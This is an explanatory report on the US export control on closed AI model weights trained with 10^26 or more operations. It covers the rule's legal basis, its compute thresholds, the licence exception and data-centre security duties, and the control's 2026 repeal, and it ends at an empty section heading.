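# The US export control on closed AI model weights trained above 10^26 operations, and its repeal

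## How US export controls work and why model weights were added to them

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, placed the weights of certain AI models under export control for the first time. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. The control covered only closed weights, which the developer keeps private, of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. It was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to begin complying, it announced that it would not do so, and on 19 November 2026 it removed the control on weights from the regulations,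 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The law, the list and the licence

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act requires BIS to restrict items that would add significantly to the military potential of a country hostile to the United States and to preserve American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, two aims that can conflict. It also calls for controls "tailored" to core technologies that could pose a serious threat. BIS implements the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items ranging from machine tools to software.

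The regulations use the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips have ECCN 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for hardware. Computers that contain such chips have 4A090, where 4 stands for computers. BIS gave model weights the new number 4E091. The E stands for technology, while software has the letter D. Classifying weights as technology had a practical effect on companies with foreign staff, described below. Goods that fall under the regulations but have no entry on the list are classed as EAR99 and mostly need no licence.

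A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Some transactions qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. Otherwise the exporter applies, and BIS decides under a review policy published in advance, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The review policy can matter as much as whether the item is on the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the treatment of certain chips bound for China and Macau by moving applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, while keeping the licence requirement.

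### What counts as an export

An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, so sending a file abroad over the internet counts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

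Model weights can go through each of these in an afternoon. If a Californian developer copies its weights to a server in Frankfurt, that is an export to Germany. Copying the file from Frankfurt to Singapore is a reexport, and if the German company running the server gives the file to another German company, that is an in-country transfer. The file stays under US jurisdiction throughout.

A customer in Frankfurt who sends a question to a model in California receives an answer but no weights. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Diffusion Rule likewise put no new restriction on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels by which one program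 sends requests to another, so people abroad could still query a model whose weights were controlled.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. For everyone else, the bureau explains in its answers to common questions, a company needs a licence if it intends to transfer controlled technology that would require a licence to be sent to the person's home country.

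BIS classed model weights as technology (the E in their classification number). This brought them within the definition of a deemed export, which covers technology and source code (a program as its author writes it) but not object code (the compiled form that a machine runs). An AI company that gave an engineer on a work visa access to its weights in San Francisco could therefore have been exporting them. To address this, BIS waived the licence requirement for such releases to people employed by companies with headquarters in the United States or in a short list of allied countries and territories.

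### Reach beyond US borders

Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US control if it was made using US technology or equipment. Without this rule, export controls would do little about chips, because much of the world's advanced chip production is outside the US and uses American tools and designs. BIS already applied a version of the rule to advanced chips, and in January 2025 it wrote a new one for model weights.

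The new version treated a data centre as a "plant", its controlled chips and servers as "major components" of the plant, and the weights as the product. If a French company had trained a model past 10^26 operations in France, on Nvidia chips subject to US control, its closed weights would have been subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Whether it needed a licence would still have depended on where the weights went and who received them. BIS justified the extension by arguing that nobody could train a model on that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips produced directly with US technology.

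The strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites a count by TechCrunch. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic, which have little to do with competition over AI. BIS usually includes Macau alongside the group, and US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Since October 2023 the chip controls have also depended on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Dubai firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing faces a licence requirement for the most advanced chips.

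### Model weights, closed and open

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its developer first designs the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement, and writes it as code. The program's output is meaningless until it is trained. During training, large quantities of data are fed through the program, and an optimization algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the desired output and adjusts the program's numerical parameters. The weights are the parameters that result from training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned.

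Weights also account for most of the cost of developing a model. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competent rival can reverse-engineer others, but nobody can work out the weights without training. BIS estimated that this training takes thousands of advanced chips several months, and a rough calculation gives a similar result. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running without a pause would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. In practice chips run well below their rated speed, so training would take longer.

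Training produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals the file avoids the cost of training the model, but still needs powerful hardware to run a large model and does not learn how to train the next one. Developers of closed models typically build in safeguards against dangerous requests, such as help with a chemical weapon, but these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

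BIS controlled only closed weights. By its account, only three groups could use a closed model's full capabilities: the original developer, parties that negotiate directly with a developer or deployer, and thieves. It left out open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also said that publishing weights helps small research groups test models for safety and small companies build on them, and noted that many of the leading translation applications came from such companies. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

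A developer might therefore need a licence to send a very large model's weights to one customer abroad, but would not need one to publish the same weights for the whole world. BIS based the exemption for published weights on the strongest models being closed, and it makes sense only as long as they stay closed.

### Why BIS wanted the control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled chips before it controlled model weights. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, because it had concluded that military and intelligence services would use AI for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and the surveillance of citizens. BIS described its rules of 17 October 2023 as reinforcing those controls. Before the Diffusion Rule, BIS was concerned about particular countries, where even small numbers of chips might do harm. With that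 rule, it also addressed large numbers of chips almost anywhere, because a large enough cluster can train a frontier model. The rule covered finished models too, because a government that cannot buy the chips may still get the weights.

BIS drew the harms it listed in the rule's preamble largely from assessments by other parts of the government. In February 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had assessed that AI models could enable military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar view on weapons that April. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides protocols and troubleshooting to someone who lacks the training to make a weapon alone.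 Much of this was a prediction about future models. BIS said that existing models had "shown concerning capabilities", and that government experts agreed the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to such misuse.

BIS also argued that any copy of the weights held abroad raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the holder is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. The evidence of diversion it cited concerned chips, which Chinese companies had bought through foreign subsidiaries when they could not import them directly. For weights, BIS argued instead that anyone who steals them can immediately send copies around the world, and no government can then recall them. It gave the example of a terrorist organization gaining permanent access to everything an advanced model could do, and called the potential risk from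 even one diversion "extreme".

BIS chose a worldwide licence requirement with exceptions, many of them conditional on security measures, instead of a flat ban. Its reasons go back to the second aim of the 2018 Act. US developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and to store models there to serve foreign customers well. Foreign companies would also find uses for AI that American ones would not. BIS assumed that foreign developers would keep producing stronger models, so it did not expect to stop capabilities from spreading permanently. It saw the control as a way to make them spread in stages, leaving time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before its weights spread.

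To identify frontier models under that approach, BIS used training compute, the number of operations used in training, as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. BIS saw no point in a lower threshold, because developers already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign sources offered models of that size. The threshold came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in which President Biden required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, one week after the Diffusion Rule took effect, but the threshold stayed in the export regulations.

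### Timeline

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the control with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule. This rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules use "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as an executive order issued after those earlier rules requires. The table uses "AI". The date of the May 2025 announcement comes from Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025).

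| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip controls and extends them to more countries |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 sets a reporting duty at 10^26 training operations |
| 13 January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
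| 12 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China and Macau |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce issues an export control order on two named Anthropic models |
| 19 November 2026 | The Remote Access Rule takes effect and removes ECCN 4E091 |

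## Which model weights were controlled

BIS defined the controlled item in a single heading on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, which covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" The heading depended on training compute, not on a model's capabilities or purpose, so a weather model and a chatbot trained with the same number of operations would have had the same classification. Elsewhere, however, BIS described its target as "dual-use" models. Technical Notes 1 to 3 under the heading defined its terms, and a separate pair, Notes 1 and 2, excluded some models that it would otherwise have covered.

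### Parameters and operations

Technical Note 1 defines parameters as "any value learned during training", such as network weights and biases (constants added to weighted sums). BIS used "parameters" as a synonym for model weights. The entry therefore did not cover a model's architecture, training code, training data or answers. It did cover altered copies, and for models made abroad, BIS specified that weights stayed in the entry after fine-tuning or quantizing (storing each number with fewer bits).

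Technical Note 2 defines operations as "mathematical operations used for pre-training and any subsequent training". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, the example BIS gave of subsequent training, adjusts the model on a smaller set of examples. Operations from both stages count towards one total. Collecting and curating the training data does not count, so a company that ran a large classifier over trillions of web pages to select training data could apparently leave that work out. BIS did not mention abandoned runs or small experiments, but the natural reading is that they don't count either, because they do not train the parameters that the company exports.

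Developers had to count all the arithmetic of training "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". BIS illustrated the count with a single layer, without biases, that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs and so has N = I × O parameters. To produce the outputs, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. Computing how each parameter should change takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per data point, or 6ND for a data set of D points.

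The same formula gives a fair estimate for a large language model if D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model processes in training. A model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS did not specify the numerical precision of the operations counted toward the threshold. Its measure of chip speed, total processing performance, multiplies operations by their bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. ECCN 4E091 has no such adjustment. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer training at 8-bit precision would have reached the threshold in about half the time.

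### Data made by other models

Developers also train models on synthetic data generated by other models. If only the final model's own training counted, a company could train a very large model, keep it at home, and send abroad a small model trained on its output. Technical Note 3 deals with much of this problem. When more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data that a single other model generated, the developer must add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add all the operations used to train that model.

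Saved intermediate versions and fine-tuned variants counted as the same generating model, so a company could not stay under ten percent by rotating between versions. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest one. No operation counted twice, so if model A helped train models B and C, which both helped train model D, A's operations were included in D's total once.

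BIS wrote the ten percent test for a single generating model, but its wording for several models could also cover models whose shares exceed ten percent only when added together. A company that drew four percent of its training data from each of three closed models could not tell from the text whether to add the training operations of the largest to its own model's total.

### From chips to operations

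Developers know how much data they used, but outsiders usually have to estimate the number of operations from the hardware. At the H100's rated speed for 16-bit operations, 100,000 chips have a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assuming 35 percent utilisation, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.86 million seconds, or about 33 days.

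Utilisation is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, so the 35 percent used here is at the top of its range. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, it assumes 5 to 20 percent. The table gives the days needed to reach 10^26 operations on H100s, calculated by division.

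| Number of H100s | 15% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 772 days | 463 days | 331 days |
| 50,000 | 154 days | 93 days | 66 days |
| 100,000 | 77 days | 46 days | 33 days |
| 200,000 | 39 days | 23 days | 17 days |

A company with 10,000 chips would need most of a year even under good conditions. The 33-day run takes about 79 million chip-hours, which would cost $120 million to $240 million at Epoch's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and more than twice that at 15 percent utilisation.

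BIS counted the operations used in training, not the hours the chips ran, so an inefficient cluster would take longer to reach 10^26 operations but would not change the legal count.

### Published weights and models built on them

Note 1 excludes parameters that are "published". BIS used the general definition in its regulations, under which technology is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A model that anyone can download, but under terms that forbid passing it on, might therefore still have been controlled. BIS did not discuss that case.

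Many companies take an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. Note 1 excludes these models too, unless the additional training takes more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations "defined in Note 2", whichever is higher.

The entry has two notes numbered 2. Technical Note 2 defines operations in general, while Note 2 gives a specific number of operations based on the best open model, as described below. BIS almost certainly meant Note 2. A quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, which suggests that BIS chose the two limits to be equal at the original threshold and expected the percentage limit to apply once Note 2 gave a higher number.

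BIS gave the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 in the rule's preamble. The higher figure in the regulatory text applied, because that text binds exporters and the preamble only explains the rule. A company close to the limit would still have had reason to ask BIS first.

### The threshold that could rise

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not intend the 10^26 threshold to be permanent. Its press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), said the controls would "initially" apply at that level. The rule would not control closed models less powerful than the best open model, even if they were above the threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one.

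Note 2 excludes any closed model trained with fewer operations than a threshold. The threshold is the estimated number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most capable published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability is judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". To give exporters certainty, BIS added that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improve.

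If matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 is not controlled, but one trained with 4 × 10^26 is. If someone publishes a method a year later that matches the open model with 10^26 operations, the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26 and the first closed model remains uncontrolled. Note 2 has no effect while the estimate of the operations needed to match the best open model is below 10^26, because the heading doesn't cover models trained with so few operations.

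Note 2 compares models by training operations rather than performance, so the result can differ from what BIS announced. For example, an open developer might publish the best open model along with its training method, which needs only 5 × 10^25 operations, while a rival's closed model took 1.5 × 10^26 and scores worse. Under the press release, the closed model would be free of control because it is weaker. Under the regulatory text, it would stay controlled because it took more operations. Conversely, a closed developer with efficient secret methods could beat the best open model with fewer operations than the published methods would need, and its model would escape control despite being stronger. BIS believed that closed developers had such methods, since it attributed part of their lead to proprietary advances in algorithms.

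How far the threshold would have risen by 2026 depends on that estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth in the largest runs' training compute at 4.6 times a year. If capability and compute moved together, a four-month gap would put the line at about three-fifths of the largest closed run, and only the very largest models would have remained under control. If open developers reached the same capability with less compute, using methods they published, the line might have stayed below 10^26.

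Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. BIS cited cyberattacks among its reasons for the control. But because the threshold relied on general benchmarks, a longer lag in cyber capabilities alone would have kept it lower only as far as it affected the aggregate score.

An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if they had published any. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification. BIS's question-and-answer web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered chips, data centres and country allocations but contained no guidance on which closed models Note 2 released from control.

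### Hard cases

If a company downloads the best open model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, adds 2.4 × 10^25 of its own and keeps the result private, the total is 1.14 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The regulatory text excludes this model because the addition is below 2.5 × 10^25. Under the preamble's figure it would be controlled, since the limit there would be either 2 × 10^25 or a quarter of the Note 2 number, and that quarter could be at most 2.25 × 10^25 if the open model itself set the line. With 3 × 10^25 of additional training, the model is controlled under either figure. These allowances don't apply when the starting model is closed, so a closed model at 9 × 10^25 would come under control after another 10^25 operations.

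A small model distilled from a controlled one (trained on its output) could also be controlled. For example, a large model might take 2 × 10^26 operations to train and a small one only 10^24, half of them on unpublished answers from the large model. Technical Note 3 would add the large model's training to the small model's total, putting the small model at more than twice the threshold. If those answers made up only nine percent of the small model's training, they would not meet the ten percent test, and its total would be 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold.

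This provision could apply even when the two models came from different companies. A start-up that paid for ordinary access to a closed model and trained its own model on the answers could have ended up with controlled weights, even though the access itself was unrestricted. To find out, it would have needed to know how many operations had gone into training the closed model, which developers often don't disclose. Epoch AI had training compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models it recorded for 2023.

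Splitting a training run between two companies would not have avoided the control, which applied to a model regardless of who trained it. If one company had trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and transferred the weights to another, which added 5 × 10^25, the finished model would have reached 1.1 × 10^26 and been controlled. The first company's copy and the transfer between the companies would not have been controlled. Publishing the weights before the second company's training would not have exempted the finished model, because the added training was twice the fixed limit for models derived from open ones. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each would have remained uncontrolled, even if a product used both to answer a question.

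Reinforcement learning could take a model over the threshold long after pre-training had ended. A developer might pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later add 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, which would take about 17 days on 100,000 H100s at 10 percent utilisation. Most of the added operations would generate attempts for the model to learn from, rather than update its parameters. BIS counted "all steps" of subsequent training, so the attempts very probably counted. An older version on a server abroad would stay uncontrolled, but sending the new version there would be an export of a controlled item. A developer that kept improving its model would therefore have had to keep a running total and check it before exporting each new version.

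If a developer publishes a controlled model, its weights are no longer controlled, and the classification of weights held by many other companies could change too. The training totals of small models distilled from it no longer include its training operations, because Technical Note 3 adds those only when the generating model's weights are unpublished. If it is now the most capable open model, it could also raise the threshold in Note 2, so that some closed models trained by rivals are no longer controlled. If that threshold rose to 3 × 10^26 operations, the allowance for private models derived from open ones would rise to a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10^25.

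### How many models passed 10^26

BIS did not say how many closed models the control covered in January 2025. It called models of that size "next generation," which suggests that it knew of few or none. It expected the whole rule to add about 800 submissions, but did not say how many would concern weights.

Epoch AI's data also suggest that the control covered almost no models at first. The first model in the data with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the rule took effect. Epoch can record only publicly known models, so the data would omit any that a company had trained but not yet announced.

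For later years, Epoch projected the number from trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released. Its median projection, from May 2025, was 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. For 2027, it projected about 10 in a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, and about 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch made these projections a year and a half before the repeal, and they differ by a factor of eight for the period in which the repeal took effect.

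The figures for closed models are especially uncertain. When a company discloses too little about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, so a model with an estimate near 10^26 operations could be above or below the threshold. The projections also leave out notable models that have no compute estimate, although Epoch thinks including them would change the totals less than the choice of scenario does.

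Even an exact count of this kind would differ from the number of models under ECCN 4E091. Epoch includes open models, which BIS excluded, and when one model is distilled from another, it does not add the original model's training operations to the distilled model's total. It also counts a base model and everything fine-tuned from it as one. For example, the open models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under the export rule, each version had its own parameters, so a developer with one closed base model above 10^26 operations and five fine-tuned versions would have held six sets of controlled weights but appeared once in Epoch's count.

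## When a licence was needed and when it would have been refused

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send model weights classified under ECCN 4E091 to any destination in the world, and it offered only one licence exception. Before sending the weights anywhere, a developer had to determine whether the step counted as an export, reexport or in-country transfer, whether the exception covered it and, if not, how BIS would judge a licence application.

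### Whether the weights had moved

BIS controlled the movement of weights, so a lab that trained a model in Texas and kept the weights there, or copied them to its servers in Oregon, needed no licence however large the model was. It needed a licence or an exception to send a copy out of the United States, even to its own server. The compliance date was 15 May 2025. A copy already abroad on that date could probably have stayed where it was, since keeping a file is not an export, but sending it to a third country would have been a reexport.

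BIS waived the licence requirement for some deemed exports, meaning releases of weights to foreign staff. In the preamble it applied the waiver to "persons employed" by American and listed allied companies, but in the regulation it wrote "permanent regular employees". A Californian lab could therefore show controlled weights to an Indian or Chinese engineer on its permanent staff without a licence. A visiting academic or short-term contractor might have fallen outside the waiver. The employer's home country mattered more than the engineer's. A company with an Indian parent needed a licence to show controlled weights to an Indian engineer in its California office.

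### One exception to a worldwide requirement

The licence requirement applied worldwide, including to allies such as Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS based it on regional stability, one of the standard grounds for control in its regulations, and added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. Its older prohibitions on particular end users and end uses still applied. BIS expected to allow most exports to allies, but argued that a worldwide requirement would let it attach conditions even to low-risk transactions.

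License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only exception open to controlled weights. It relied on a list of the United States and 18 foreign destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had picked places whose governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Several allied governments left off the list objected.

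A recipient could use the AIA exception if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a listed country. It could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, if the storage facility met BIS's security standards. Under the exception, an American company could therefore keep weights in Jakarta, but an Indonesian company could not receive them in Amsterdam.

The rule was harder to interpret for companies with mixed ownership. BIS stated in the preamble that nobody could use AIA to supply a company whose ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. But the regulation itself required only a headquarters *or* an ultimate parent in a listed country, so read literally, it would have allowed exporters to supply a British subsidiary of an Emirati group. BIS would almost certainly have followed its preamble, so a careful exporter would have applied for a licence.

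Exporters of chips under AIA had to collect a signed certificate from the buyer and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Exporters of weights did not have to do this, but they had to make sure that the recipient had put the security measures in place.

### What a data centre had to do

BIS took the security standards from its guidelines for validated end users, which were data centre operators it had vetted in advance and allowed to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Three paragraphs of those guidelines applied to stored weights, whether or not the facility was validated.

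Under the baseline requirements in paragraph 14, a data centre had to follow the security controls that the US government requires of cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, plus nine others. It had to treat weights as highly sensitive information, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to its compliance every year. BIS also banned windows in the server core and required either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system on the perimeter with a 15-minute response time.

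Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over a network. Operators had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They also had to cap every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights at the data rate its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API, secured against attempts to extract the model.

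A one-terabyte model would take six months to transfer out at about 63 kilobytes a second. If a token takes up four bytes, that is roughly 16,000 tokens a second, which a chat service would reach with a little over 300 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. Any popular service would therefore have come under the stricter requirement, although most would have used an API anyway.

Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and to run a programme to detect insider threats. The operator could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists or to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a Group D:5 country. People who had worked for a private company based in those places needed extra vetting but were not disqualified.

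BIS delayed all three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, giving companies 365 days from publication to comply with them and 120 days to comply with the rest of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Between May 2025 and January 2026, exporters could apparently have used AIA for weights in a facility that did not yet meet the standards. This was never tested, because BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements due in May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

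BIS was inconsistent about whether the security duties applied in allied countries. In its overview of the strategy, it aimed them at places with "heightened risks of diversion", a description unlikely to cover the Netherlands. But in the regulation, the only authorisation for weights under AIA carries the storage condition wherever the facility is, so on that wording a data centre in Amsterdam had to meet the same standards as one in Mumbai.

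### How BIS would have judged an application

An exporter that did not qualify for the exception had to apply for a licence, and most such applicants faced a presumption of denial. The presumption applied to any recipient whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside the listed countries. BIS justified this by the need to examine each recipient's security and the risk of diversion with the same care. The presumption left room for approval, whereas BIS adopted a plain "policy of denial" for chips beyond a country's cap. But BIS gave no criteria for overcoming the presumption on weights, so an Indian or Brazilian applicant could not have known what evidence would be enough.

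The table shows how the regulation treated controlled weights sent abroad.

| Recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent | Stored in a listed country | Stored elsewhere, outside Macau and Group D:5 | Stored in Macau or Group D:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In listed countries | AIA, with security duties | AIA, with security duties | Licence required, no stated presumption |
| Elsewhere | Licence required, presumption of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial |

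The top right cell is odd. An American company that wanted to keep weights at its own office in Beijing could not use AIA, but the regulation's presumption of denial did not cover it either, because its headquarters were in the United States. BIS's preamble describes the policy in two other ways. One passage applies the presumption of denial to "every" application. Another goes by destination, with a presumption of approval for listed countries and of denial for all others. Under either version, BIS would have started from refusal in the Beijing case, and it is hard to imagine a different outcome under the regulation.

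BIS would normally have issued a licence for weights for four years. It limited licences for the most advanced chips to one year.

### Models trained abroad on US-designed chips

Section 734.9(l) of the regulations, the foreign direct product rule for weights, extended these controls to models that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre with controlled chips as the plant that made the weights. BIS had previously applied the corresponding rule for chips only to shipments bound for certain groups of countries. The Diffusion Rule removed that limit, so a chip made in Taiwan with US technology came under US control wherever it was going.

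BIS set no minimum share of covered hardware, so on the natural reading, weights trained partly on Nvidia chips and partly on chips outside US control would have been controlled. Finishing the training on other hardware would not have removed the control, because BIS specified that further training did not change the weights' status. A developer would have had to avoid covered chips altogether to stay outside the rule.

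The developer could train the model and keep it in the same place without asking BIS. When it moved the weights, it faced the same licence requirement, exception and presumption as an American company. BIS said so in the preamble, although section 734.9(l) cites the review policy for chips instead of the one for weights. This was probably a drafting slip, because the chip policy applies only to chips and related items.

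### Cloud providers that train for foreign customers

A foreign company could also rent computing capacity in the United States and train its model there. The cloud provider would hand over the weights when training ended. If the customer was the company's US subsidiary and received the weights in the United States, no export had taken place, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent within hours.

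BIS dealt with this through its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs, or red flags, that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag 28 covered anyone providing computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries. The provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

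BIS's preamble described only US cloud providers located in the United States and customers that were US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The guidance itself did not include those limits, so a Japanese provider training a model for an Indian customer would have had reason to ask the same question.

The red flag did not prohibit the training. An Indian company could have rented American chips, trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept the weights in Virginia while its staff in Bangalore used the model remotely. Sending the weights to Bangalore would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial. But some providers had stricter obligations because of the conditions attached to their chips.

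### How the chip limits fitted in

For chips, BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies from the listed countries could generally buy advanced chips for use in those countries without a licence, while buyers in Macau and Group D:5 remained under the existing strict controls. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 16,000 TPP each. A country whose government gave security assurances could have its cap raised to as much as double. BIS presumed approval up to the cap and denied applications beyond it. Small buyers could use a low-volume exception for up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. Validated end users could exceed these limits. Those from listed countries could build data centres almost anywhere, but could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than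 7 percent in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An operator approved for a single country had a separate limit there, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027.

The country cap alone would not have prevented a training run past 10^26 operations. A company that obtained all 50,000 chips could have finished such a run in 66 days at 35 percent utilisation. BIS expected the frontier to keep advancing when it set the limits, and it put the allowance for operators approved in a single country about 12 months behind the largest clusters.

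It also restricted such training directly. Without BIS's permission, a validated end user and its parents and subsidiaries could not train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries, or rent out computing capacity for training one to a company based outside them. Buyers of chips under AIA had to certify that they would not rent them out for that purpose. A validated American cloud provider therefore could not have accepted the Indian customer in Virginia without permission, even though red flag 28 alone would only have required it to ask questions.

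The chip conditions limited where companies could train very large models, and the control on weights then restricted where they could keep the weights. If an Indian company had nevertheless trained such a model at home on chips obtained under licence, section 734.9(l) would have made the weights subject to US export controls. The company could have kept and used the weights in India, or published them, without a licence. It would have needed one to send a copy to its own office in Singapore, and BIS would have been inclined to refuse it.

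### Four cases worked through

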